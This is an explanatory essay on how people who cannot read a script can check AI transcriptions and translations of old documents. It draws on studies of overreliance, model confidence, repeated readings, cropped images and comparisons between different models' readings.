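If the AI is the member with the answer, the descendant is fairly well placed to check it. He shares a language with the model, and once it suggests that a scrawl is "Margaret", he may be able to pick out the letters. The collector fails the first and third conditions. If a model argued from grammar and parallel texts that a word on her leaf means "temple", she could not check any of the argument.

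Even a quotation from the source may not help a reader who doesn't know the language. An English reader can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm from a highlighted sentence that says so, but a reader who knows no Georgian could not confirm it from the same sentence in Georgian. A useful explanation would have to be about something she can see. For example, if a model reads the width of the pilgrim's island as "ccc" and marks the three letters on the image, she can count them.

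### The effort of checking

Even when people can check an AI's answer, they may decide that it is not worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as such a choice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked, and weighs the effort of each option against the value of being right. People should therefore overrely less when checking gets easier or mistakes have worse consequences.

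The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about one time in five. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

Highlighting the path made no measurable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50, because tracing a path there was much easier than finding one. Listing the same path as moves, such as "left, up, right", was no better than giving no explanation. When the highlighting changed colour where the path hit a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

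In the last experiment, participants could earn more by working without the highlighted path. They gave up more pay for it in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for a written one. They therefore seem to have valued explanations according to how much work they saved.

By this reasoning, the descendant will check more names if the software shows each one beside its image than if he has to find it on the page. The collector's problem is different because she cannot read her leaf however hard she looks at it. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes because anyone with enough patience could solve one without specialist knowledge, and a larger bonus made people check more carefully. Effort helps the collector only if she can use it for a check within her abilities, such as counting letters, or for finding someone who knows the script.

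The simulated explanations were better than real ones because every error showed up as a path through a wall. But an AI that misreads a word may well give a reasonable-sounding justification for it.

### Fluent answers and visible contradictions

Fluent wording gives people little reason to check. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru et al., 2022) cites research suggesting that fluent but inaccurate translations do not reduce people's trust in the software. It also cites a test in which Google Translate translated hospital discharge instructions into Chinese. Advice to stop taking a kidney medicine until the patient had spoken to a doctor became advice to keep taking it.

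Adding a fluent explanation to a wrong answer can make people more likely to accept it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. They chose questions that most people got wrong in a trial run. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

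| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, while links made them less likely to accept wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may already have been more careful. The links led to pages in English, but the source of an AI reading is a text the lay user cannot read.

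Participants were somewhat less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. One contradictory explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million out of 430 million. Most people still accepted the AI's answer, even though the texts were short and needed no specialist knowledge. Kim and colleagues note that contradictions may have little effect when they are harder to spot.

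A lay user can look for contradictions in a translation or a plain-language version. If an island is 300 miles wide on one page and 200 on another, something is wrong. But the AI's bias toward likely text can remove such clues. For example, if a model corrects a pupil's wrong sum, the teacher won't see the contradiction that would have alerted them.

### Doubts, warnings and follow-up questions

An AI could also include warnings about uncertainty in its readings. Kim and colleagues review experiments in which software highlighted uncertain passages or added phrases expressing doubt, and report that only some kinds of warning helped people to rely on AI appropriately. Models' stated confidence often does not match their accuracy. Models that transcribe unfamiliar scripts also rarely leave gaps, so the collector can infer very little from the absence of a warning.

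People sometimes have doubts and then drop them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used it to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. Participants whose final work contained more of the errors tended to skip the instructions and copy whole sections at once. Some hesitated over an answer, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the error. Those who overrelied least read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently after checking the chatbot's answer. The study does not show that any of these habits cause or prevent overreliance, and lay users cannot start by carefully reading a source they are unable to read.

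In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong 13 times, and people accepted it 9 of those times. Their average confidence was 6.15 out of 7 when they accepted wrong answers and 5.97 when they accepted correct ones. The researchers then had them retry the questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or telling it that it was wrong. People changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. One reason they gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

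### What expertise changes

Training can make people more willing to reject an AI's answer without making them better at choosing which answers to reject. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective. When they saw an AI verdict, it was right 80% of the time. The table shows how often each group judged wrongly.

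| | Tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Items the AI got wrong, verdict hidden | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Items the AI got wrong, verdict shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Items the AI got wrong, verdict and written reasoning shown | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Items the AI got right, verdict hidden | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Items the AI got right, verdict shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |

Even without seeing the AI's verdict, both the tutors and the other group misjudged more than half of the items that the AI got wrong. Their overreliance rates, 66% for the tutors and 75.5% for the other group, therefore include many mistakes they would have made anyway. Seeing the wrong verdicts raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 for the other group.

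The tutors resisted wrong verdicts better, but they also overruled more correct ones. Averaged over all versions of the task, the tutors were right 71.2% of the time and the others 74.7%, and both groups would have done better by always following the AI. But without AI the tutors did no better than the others, so they were not really experts at this task. The results may reflect the tutors' confidence in their own judgement more than their skill.

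The museum visitors who were highly proficient in Spanish could check each sentence, and misleading translations did not fool them. Partial knowledge gave much less protection. Someone with a year of Latin may notice a garbled word in an AI reading of a charter but miss a fluent mistranslation in the next line. Even expertise does not always protect people. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which specialists in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) could trust wrong AI answers too much when helpful-looking diagrams came with them.

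### Tasks that participants could have done themselves

Deng and colleagues point out that most research on trust in AI has involved people who had some expertise or could use general knowledge. That is also true of most of the experiments here.

| Study | Task | Could participants have done it without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Solving mazes | Yes, given enough time |
| Chen and colleagues | Judging praise | Yes, with about 70% accuracy |
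| Liu and colleagues | Quiz, summary and trip plan | Yes, but more slowly |
| Kim and colleagues | Answering obscure factual questions | Rarely from memory, but they could have looked up the answers |
| Xiao and colleagues | Matching Spanish messages to pictures | No, for the 63 with no Spanish |

Only those 63 museum visitors were in the position of a lay user, but the reasons people accept wrong answers probably apply to lay users at least as strongly. In the maze experiments, people accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones, and reading an unknown script is harder than solving any of those mazes.

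The remedies may not carry over so well. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people overrely on AI less when they have to engage with a task before seeing its answer. The descendant can try this by attempting a line of handwriting first, but the collector cannot attempt anything, so she needs new information in a form she can understand. Xiao and colleagues mention one attempt to provide this, in which Ki, Duh and Carpuat found that feedback based on questions about a translation helped people decide whether it was safe to share.

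Some people limit when they use AI rather than trying to judge each answer. Deng and colleagues interviewed 20 American clinicians about treating patients whose language they did not share. One surgeon used Google Translate only for Spanish, where she could tell whether the result was right. A kidney specialist preferred a human interpreter for complex conversations requiring a patient's consent, partly because nobody would back a doctor who had relied on Google. But a family doctor had turned to Google Translate "out of sheer desperation", usually for rarer languages when no interpreter was available. Doctors were least able to check the translation in those cases.

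## Asking the same model again

A user who knows neither the script nor the language can still ask a model to read a page again, ask how sure it is, tell it to correct its mistakes, or show it a different view of the page. How much this reveals depends on the cause of the error. If the model found two letters almost equally likely, it may choose the other one next time. If it misreads a shape every time, or its language prior strongly favours the wrong word, it will probably repeat the error.

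### Repeating the request

The repeat request should go in a new conversation, with the same image and wording. In the old conversation, the first reading is part of the model's input, so the model may copy it.

A second reading can differ from the first because models often choose among several likely pieces of text instead of always writing the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely piece, though the output can still vary between runs. Chat app users generally cannot change this setting.

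If two readings differ in more than spacing or punctuation, at least one is wrong at that point. A descendant who gets "Hannah" from one reading of a family letter and "Harriet" from the next knows which word to check. Two identical readings rule out only the errors that vary between attempts, and the model repeats many errors each time.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, had two models each extract names, dates and amounts from invoices and order forms five times. They measured how well agreement among the five answers separated correct values from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The results were between 0.54 and 0.73. The researchers attribute this to systematic errors, where a model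 returns the same wrong value every time. Some of these errors were in selection, such as taking the wrong date from the page, so the figures don't measure misreading alone.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) offers a rough comparison from a task other than transcription. GPT-5.4 twice sorted the same research records by whether they belonged in a review. The first run missed 55 of the 316 records that belonged. The second run found 15 of those and missed the other 40 again, so comparing the runs would have exposed about a quarter of the first run's misses. The two runs had almost the same overall accuracy.

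Models whose answers vary less between runs may also be more accurate. Levchenko had eight models transcribe the same 20 Russian documents every day for a week. Gemini 2.5 Pro varied least and was the most accurate, with 96% of words right on average, while Claude 3.5 varied most and got 83% right. This helps users choose a model, but it is little help in judging whether a particular word is correct.

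### Three identical readings of a Hebrew page

Source Library, a project that transcribes and translates thousands of old books, found an extreme case of consistent error in 2026. It gave pages in five scripts to Google's Gemini models, three times each, at temperature zero. For a page from a Hebrew manuscript of the Key of Solomon, a book of magic, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite returned an identical text of 15,957 characters all three times. Gemini 3 Flash returned three different readings of about 600 characters.

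Someone who trusted consistency would have chosen the long reading. It begins with plausible instructions for making a magic ring, then spends thousands of characters repeating a sentence about a great secret hidden from the wise.

With a little randomness (a temperature of 0.3), however, Flash Lite gave three different outputs for every Hebrew and Arabic page, though its Tibetan readings stayed identical. In later tests, the same model also produced outputs of 12,050 and 10,096 characters for the Key of Solomon page, perhaps because the settings had changed. A user who repeats a request on another day, or in an app that adds some randomness, may therefore see differences that three quick repeats would miss.

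Exact matching can also make a good reading look bad. Flash's readings of Sanskrit pages seldom matched each other exactly, but they shared 98% of their characters, differing in only about 30 of 1,700. So the user should look at how much two readings differ, and where. If the differences are few and scattered, the user can check those places, but if the readings have little in common, there is no reason to trust either.

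### Comparing lengths

The length of the long Hebrew reading was enough to give it away. The output-length comparison divides the number of characters in one model's reading by the number in another's. These are Source Library's first results for three Hebrew pages:

| Page | Flash | Flash Lite | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asis rimonim (manuscript) | 640 | 2,859 | 4.5 |
| Sefer ha-bahir (print) | 621 | 4,735 | 7.6 |
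| Key of Solomon (manuscript) | 587 | 15,957 | 27.2 |

Source Library considers it almost certain that a model is inventing text if it writes at least five times as much as another. The collector could make a similar check without a second model by counting the lines on her leaf and the marks in a typical line. Twenty lines of 40 marks come to about 800 characters. She should allow a wide margin, since some scripts combine several characters into one shape, but the leaf still could not hold 16,000.

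This check catches loops, long invented passages and large omissions, but misses changed names or numbers and inventions of about the right length.

Paying for a larger model did not solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 10,165 characters for the Key of Solomon page and 16,400 for the other manuscript. Source Library attributes the failures to handwriting, because Pro's reading of the printed page was a normal length. But Flash Lite wrote over 4,500 characters for that printed page, so handwriting cannot be the whole explanation.

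Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its working before answering, made the biggest difference. Flash reasoned by default, producing about 7,700 tokens (words or parts of words) of working per page, while Pro and Flash Lite did not. With reasoning on, Flash Lite's output for the Key of Solomon page fell from 10,096 characters to 573, and Pro's fell from 10,117 to 1,009 in one test and 566 in another. Using a sharper image without reasoning made no difference.

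The shorter readings describe different things, although Source Library calls reasoning a cure. Flash's text is about a disc of pure silver, weighing as much as five gold coins, to hang around the neck. Pro's 1,009-character text mentions a new clay vessel, a copper seal and a piece of lead to tie to a sick person's arm. Both begin at section 47, so they seem to come from the same part of the page. At least one must be largely wrong, and perhaps both are.

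Source Library did not score either reading against a correct text. It called Flash's reading clean because it was short and coherent, but an invented passage can be both. A normal length therefore shows only that the model did not run on or leave out most of the page. The evidence is also very limited, since the first test used three Hebrew pages and the results on reasoning come from a single page.

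### Asking how sure the model is

A model can state its confidence as a percentage, but it produces that number in the same way as the rest of its text. The percentage may not reflect the probability the model assigned to each word.

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) compared the two kinds of confidence in small models. The models identified dishes in 100 photographs by choosing from four options, first using clear images and then using blurred, tilted, darkened or otherwise damaged ones. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 22% in the darkest photographs, slightly worse than guessing, but its stated confidence there was still 87%.

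The probabilities that the model assigned to its own words were much more informative than its stated confidence. In most conditions they separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC above 0.9, while stated confidence was usually near 0.5. But in the darkest photographs the probabilities also stayed high and their AUROC fell to 0.62, so neither measure would give users much warning about a badly underexposed page.

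Larger models' stated confidence is also unreliable when they read real documents. In Jin and colleagues' test, it had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74, about the same as agreement among five answers. One model mistook an invoice's print date for its issue date and gave that answer 94% confidence.

A model's stated confidence may not depend much on its reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that when researchers varied parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's written reasoning, its confidence in what it had seen barely moved in 64% to 73% of cases. Training intended to make the model's confidence figures more accurate raised that share to between 70% and 79%.

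A user can test a model's confidence figures by asking for one on a clear page and another on a photograph too dark to read. If the figure does not change, it carries no information. If it drops, such figures may help the user decide which lines to check first, but a high figure is still no reason to skip checking.

Some transcription tools use the underlying probabilities, which chat apps seldom show. *HistoRAG* (2026), a system for local history archives, scores each line by the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

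c = exp[(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the line and p(tᵢ) is the probability of token i. If a line has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one, a surname, with 0.30, the score is 0.93, which looks reassuring. The system therefore also records the lowest probability in the line, in this case 0.30 for the surname.

Even these probabilities miss many errors. In *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025), a recogniser for Old Nepali manuscripts got 941 tokens wrong, and its probabilities flagged only 236 of them. The correct token was among its top three guesses for 127 of those 236, which would help someone who reads Nepali fix them.

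In models that reason before answering, uncertainty in the final answer may be a poor sign of error. In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), it predicted hallucinations worse than chance did. Uncertainty in the reasoning text predicted them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.786, and the length of the reasoning predicted them almost as well. Unusually long reasoning about a short line could therefore be a warning sign, though this finding comes from other visual tasks and may not apply to transcription.

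Digital Humanities Craft's *About coOCR/HTR* describes a transcription tool that labels text as confident, uncertain or problematic, because people put too much trust in high percentages. The labels may discourage that, but their reliability depends on the judgements used to assign them.

An outright refusal is more informative. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition*, Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan (2026) gave several models 2,465 handwritten lines. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to transcribe five of them, even when the researchers retried. All five were unusually hard even for a fluent Urdu reader. But the lines it did transcribe had an average character error rate of 26.6%, so the absence of a refusal was little evidence of accuracy. Another model, InternVL3.5-8B, produced fluent Urdu that had nothing to do with the handwriting.

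### Asking for corrections

Crosilla and colleagues tested whether models could improve their own transcriptions. They showed each model the image and its previous answer, and asked it to fix spelling and missed words, then the layout, then any remaining errors. The table gives character error rates before and after the three rounds for modern English handwriting and 18th-century Italian letters.

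| Model | English, before | English, after | Italian, before | Italian, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.75% | 1.39% | 33.53% | 36.56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.71% | 1.74% | 37.86% | 37.92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.75% | 8.55% | 20.55% | 20.08% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.30% | 5.06% | 28.76% | 31.11% |
| Pixtral-12B | 2.92% | 10.03% | 52.73% | 54.17% |

No model improved consistently, and the smaller downloadable ones mostly got worse. All of them date from 2024, so current models may do better.

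Levchenko suggests there was no progress because models given both the image and a transcription seemed to read the page afresh instead of editing the text. They did no better than when they read it without a transcription. Given only the transcription, they consistently made it worse. Asking for corrections may therefore amount to repeating the request, with the disadvantage that the model has already seen an answer.

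Asking a model to correct a transcription can help when the transcription comes from another program. Yaqoob and colleagues gave models the Urdu lines along with transcriptions from Tesseract and UTRNet, which had character error rates of 72% and 31%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's error rate fell only slightly with Tesseract's text, from 17.2% to 16.1%, but fell to 14.1% with UTRNet's. Claude Sonnet 5's error rate fell from 26.6% to 20.8% with UTRNet's text.

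Corrections by a weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raised the error rate of UTRNet's text from 30.8% to 33.6%, making 1,027 lines worse and 997 better. A lay user has no direct way to tell whether their own model's corrections improve a text or make it worse.

If a model changes a word when asked for corrections, it is worth checking that word and keeping both versions. The second version may not be better, since a request to find mistakes may lead a model to change text that was right. If nothing changes, the model may have repeated its earlier answer without finding anything new on the page.

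### Showing the model less of the page

Changing the image can reveal errors that the model repeats when asked again about the same image. If the surrounding text or pictures are leading the model to the wrong word, cropping them out may change the answer.

In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested this with SceneFaith, a set of 781 computer-generated images. Each image has a misspelt word, outlined in red, in a scene that suggests the usual spelling, such as "ieopard" in a setting that suggests a leopard. The researchers asked 15 models to return only the text inside the outline, then sorted the answers into the printed spelling, the usual spelling and anything else.

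Every model sometimes replaced a clearly printed unusual spelling with the usual one. Rewriting rates ranged from 8.45% to 58.51% and averaged 26.35%. Every item in SceneFaith is meant to trigger this error, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models rewrite ordinary signs or pages.

The researchers then gave four of the models the same words with less of the surrounding image. In one version they painted everything outside the outline grey. In another they cropped the image to the word and a small margin, and enlarged it where necessary. The table shows how often each model wrote the usual spelling.

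| Model | Full image | Surroundings in grey | Cropped word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.58% | 11.01% | 5.63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.96% | 2.43% | 2.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.16% | 2.56% | 3.59% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.43% | 24.33% | 7.55% |

The models also copied more words correctly. GPT-5.2 reproduced the printed spelling for 67.35% of the full images and 89.88% of the crops. The grey version left the word's pixels, size and position unchanged, so the improvement with that version must come from removing the surroundings. Part of the improvement from cropping probably comes from enlarging the word.

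Some rewriting remained because models can guess a word's usual spelling from the word itself. They rewrote 14% of words whose usual spelling had four or five letters and 45% of those with ten or more, possibly because a single wrong letter leaves most of a long word intact.

Blurring the print made all 15 models rewrite more, and GPT-5.5's rate rose from 19.46% to 40.20%. A sharp close-up of a doubtful word is therefore probably a better second view than another photograph of the whole page.

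When the crop and the full page give different readings of a word, the model's reading depends on context, but the crop is not always right. Old or faint writing may be unreadable without its surroundings. On Levchenko's Russian pages, GPT-4o's character error rate rose from 9.23% on whole pages to 23.75% on single lines. The crop deserves more weight when the letters are clear and the spelling is odd. If both views give the same reading, context is less likely to have caused it, but the model may still have misread the letters or corrected the spelling based on the word alone.

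### Why reasoning can stop a loop and still change a word

Reasoning shortened the runaway Hebrew readings, but in SceneFaith it seemed to make some models less faithful. Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL in three sizes. With reasoning, rewriting rose from 19.46% to 37.90% in the smallest model and from 27.53% to 44.43% in the middle one, but barely changed in the largest.

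In one example, the image contained "uher", and the ordinary version of the smallest model copied it. The reasoning version wrote "uher" in its working, questioned it and answered "usher".

The two results are compatible because they concern different errors. Source Library measured length, which can show that a loop has stopped but not whether the remaining words are right. SceneFaith asked for a word or short phrase at a time, which leaves little room for a loop but would reveal a single changed letter. A model that reasons before answering may avoid repeating itself for pages but also have more opportunity to treat an odd spelling as a mistake. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) similarly proposes that such models sometimes favour reasoning over visual input.

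The models also differed in how they were made. Source Library switched reasoning on and off within a Gemini model, while the Qwen versions are separately trained, and the difference in training could explain some of the gap. Turning reasoning on may also have no effect. When Lee and colleagues tried it with two small models, neither wrote any real reasoning, and the amount of rewriting hardly changed.

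If an AI's reading runs on far too long, the user has good reason to try reasoning mode. For an unusual surname, it would be safer to compare the readings with and without reasoning mode than to assume that its slower answer is better.

### Accepting only readings that survive

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, turned changed views into a rule for accepting or rejecting a reading. Their program makes four slightly altered copies of an image by shifting, cropping or resizing it, and the model reads all five versions. The program then does the following:

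1. It discards any reading that is too long for the space the writing occupies.
2. It stops and rejects the image if fewer than three readings are left.
3. It finds the most common reading, and rejects the image if there is a tie.
4. It accepts that reading if at least half of the remaining ones match it exactly and the others are not too different.

The researchers tested it on photographs of single words and short texts, such as those on signs. With LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that tends to produce too much text, the program accepted readings for 89.5% of the images in one collection. The average character error rate was 110.5% for all the model's original readings and 8.4% for the accepted ones. The share of readings with at least two errors per correct character fell from 3.37% to 0.03%. Choosing about the same number of readings by the model's own token probabilities gave an average error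 rate of 30.9%.

Smaller errors often survived. The accepted readings were exactly right 76.69% of the time, and the rejected ones would have been right 13.22% of the time. For every 1,000 images, that works out as follows:

| | Exactly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 686 | 209 |
| **Rejected** | 14 | 91 |

The program removed nearly all the disastrous readings but only 91 of the 300 wrong ones. A stricter version, which required 90% of the readings to match, accepted 67.7% of the images. Two better models started with far fewer errors and improved less. Gemma3's average error rate fell from 7.4% to 3.7%, and GLM-OCR's from 6.3% to 4.0%.

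Reading five views takes about 4.5 times as long as reading one. A lay user could imitate the method by hand for a few important words, using a slightly different crop and a new conversation for each reading, though nobody in these studies tested this manual version. Comparing whole pages would be harder because five long readings will rarely match exactly. The collector could still compare the outputs character by character without knowing the script. But if the model mistakes her script for a more common one, it may do so in all five views, and the wrong reading would pass the check.

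## Comparing the readings of different models

A model that mistakes a script for a more common one may do so every time, even if the user crops the page differently or rewords the request. A model from another company may not make the same mistake. Comparing readings from different models can therefore reveal errors that repeating the request would miss, unless the models all make the same mistake.

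### Lining up the readings

As with repeated requests, each reading should come from a new conversation, so that no model sees another's answer. A program then aligns the readings word by word and marks the differences. Without alignment, one skipped word would shift every later word, and the rest of the page would look like a disagreement. The document-comparison function in a word processor is enough for this. For the pilgrim's line, the result might look like this:

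| Model A | **vnd** | die | insel | ist | bi | **ccc** | mil | wit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | **und** | die | insel | ist | bi | **cc** | mil | wit |

At least one model is wrong about the first word, and at least one about the sixth. If a script has no spaces between words, the program can align single characters instead of words. The user also has to decide what to ignore, such as differences in line breaks, punctuation and capitals.

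Sometimes two models read the same words but put the columns in a different order. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares two transcription programs on 400,000 scanned pages, first by counting character edits and then by checking which words each program found, regardless of order. If two readings contain nearly the same words but need many edits to match, the models probably read the layout differently.

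### How much agreement is worth

Suppose model A misreads a share *a* of the words and model B misreads a share *b*. Where A is wrong, B gives the same wrong word with probability *r*. The share of words with a shared error is then *ar*. Leaving aside the few words that the models misread in different ways, both are right on a share 1 − *a* − *b* + *ar*. (The last term is there because subtracting both error rates removes the shared errors twice.) The chance that an agreed word is wrong is the shared errors divided by all the agreed words:

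P(wrong, given agreement) = ar / (1 − a − b + 2ar)

When both models are accurate, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, so the result is close to *ar*.

In a text of 10,000 words, A might misread 2% of the words and B 3%. If their errors were independent, B would be wrong on only 3% of the words that A misreads, so *r* could be no higher than 3%. The table shows what happens as *r* rises.

| Chance that B repeats A's error | A's errors that the comparison reveals | A's errors that stay hidden | Agreed words that are wrong |
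|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (independent errors) | 194 | 6 | 0.06% |
| 24% | 152 | 48 | 0.50% |
| 60% | 80 | 120 | 1.23% |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 2.02% |

In the last row, the user learns no more than they would from asking one model. Published accuracy figures give *a* and *b* but not *r*, so a user cannot tell from them how strongly agreement between models supports a reading.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive a similar result for models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

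p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, and at most 5% of the time if their errors overlapped as much as possible. At a correlation of 0.25, the average measured between models' written answers, both would accept 2.1% of false claims. A model can misjudge a true-or-false claim in only one way but can misread a word in many, so two models are unlikely to give the same wrong word by chance. If they do, something on the page or in their training has probably misled both.

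### A test on 10,060 words

Humphries used English records from the 18th and 19th centuries to test how many errors a comparison finds. The main transcription, by Gemini 3 Pro, had 139 errors, not counting punctuation and capitals. A program flagged each place where Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different word, and a person checked it against the image.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
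| **Main transcription wrong** | 106 | 33 |
| **Main transcription right** | 268 | 9,653 |

The flags caught 106 of the 139 errors (76%). Only 28% of the 374 flags marked a real error in the main transcription, but a person had to check less than 4% of the text. The error rate was about 0.34% in the unflagged text (33/9,686), compared with 1.38% in the whole transcription.

All three models shared 33 of the first model's 139 errors. If the models had made their errors independently, and the other two were about as accurate as the first, both would have been wrong on about one in 5,000 of the first model's errors, so even one shared error among the 139 would have been surprising.

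About a third of these 33 were corrected spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". Another third were mostly page numbers and damaged words, where it was often unclear how to transcribe something illegible. The rest included three misread dates or numbers, two insertions and five deletions. Humphries judged that none of them changed the meaning, though a wrong date might matter to a family historian.

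The reviewers could read the handwriting and needed only a few seconds to check each flag. A descendant who can't read it would get the same 374 flags without knowing which 106 marked actual errors. If he accepted another model's reading at every flag, he would correct at most 106 errors and introduce 268, leaving at least 301 errors in the transcription.

Using one model to correct another's transcription no longer works well. Humphries's team used to give a second model the image and the best available transcription and ask for corrections, which reduced errors considerably with models such as GPT-4o. The newest models introduce about as many errors as they fix. This may be because most of the differences are the second model's mistakes when the first transcription is already very accurate. Correction still helped with the Urdu lines that Yaqoob and colleagues tested, where the original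 transcriptions were much worse.

### What to do with a flagged word

A user who cannot settle a disagreement can keep the reading from the model that does best on similar pages, write the alternative beside it and treat the word as doubtful. They can then have both versions translated to see whether the difference changes the meaning. In the pilgrim's line, only the difference between "cc" and "ccc" does. An expert with limited time can start with the flagged words that affect the meaning.

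If one reading contains a sentence that another lacks, one model may have left it out or the other may have invented it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* could not settle such cases for its two programs because it had no correct text to compare their output with. But a lay user with a single page can often see whether there is a line of writing at that point.

When two models' readings differ, the less natural one may be more accurate, because models often replace unusual spellings with usual ones.

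For some scripts, a dictionary can help settle disagreements between models. Chung and Wang (2026), in *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR*, trained models to read Manchu, a critically endangered language of China's last imperial dynasty. They tested them on 753 images of single words from manuscripts and printed books. Two vision-language models and a small traditional recogniser made 28, 32 and 34 errors. Combining the three by voting, with an 18th-century Manchu dictionary to settle disagreements, raised accuracy to 98.27%, from 96.28% for the best single model.

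A lay user with a searchable word list could check whether a word is in it without understanding the word. This check would be less useful for personal names, and it would favour standard spellings over the scribe's own.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Cheng and colleagues tested how well agreement between models filters out wrong readings, using SceneFaith, their set of 781 images of misspelt words in scenes that suggest the usual spelling. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave exactly the same answer for 474 images. Eighteen of those answers were wrong, and 16 of the 18 were the usual spelling.

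Adding a fourth model, Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, made the filter worse. All four models agreed on only 309 images. The extra model removed 165 correct answers and none of the 18 wrong ones, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 3.80% to 5.83%. Qwen copied fewer than half of the 781 words correctly, so it often disagreed with correct answers. It also wrote the usual spelling more often than the others, so it was likely to repeat their errors. A looser standard of agreement among the three original models accepted 19 more answers, but 10 of those were wrong.

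The table compares this test with the two earlier ones. The main model is Gemini 3 Pro for the English records and the most accurate of the three models for the other tests.

| | English records | Manchu words | SceneFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or images | 10,060 | 753 | 781 |
| Main model's errors | 139 | 28 | 91 |
| Errors that all three models shared | 33 | 6 | 18 |
| Main model's errors that comparison missed | 24% | 21% | 20% |
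| Disagreements where the main model was wrong | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| Agreed readings that were wrong | 0.34% | 0.87% | 3.80% |

In each of the three tests, comparing models missed between a fifth and a quarter of the main model's errors. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, and three tests are too few to establish a general rate. Readings the models agreed on were wrong about once in 290 words in the English records but once in 26 images in SceneFaith, mostly because the main model made far more errors on SceneFaith. Agreement is therefore least reliable on the pages where the user most needs reassurance. When the models disagreed, the main model was still right about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, so its reading is worth keeping if nothing else settles the question.

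### Why different models share errors

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes in other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

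Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. As models improve, comparing their readings may therefore leave fewer errors undetected in total but miss a larger share of the models' errors.

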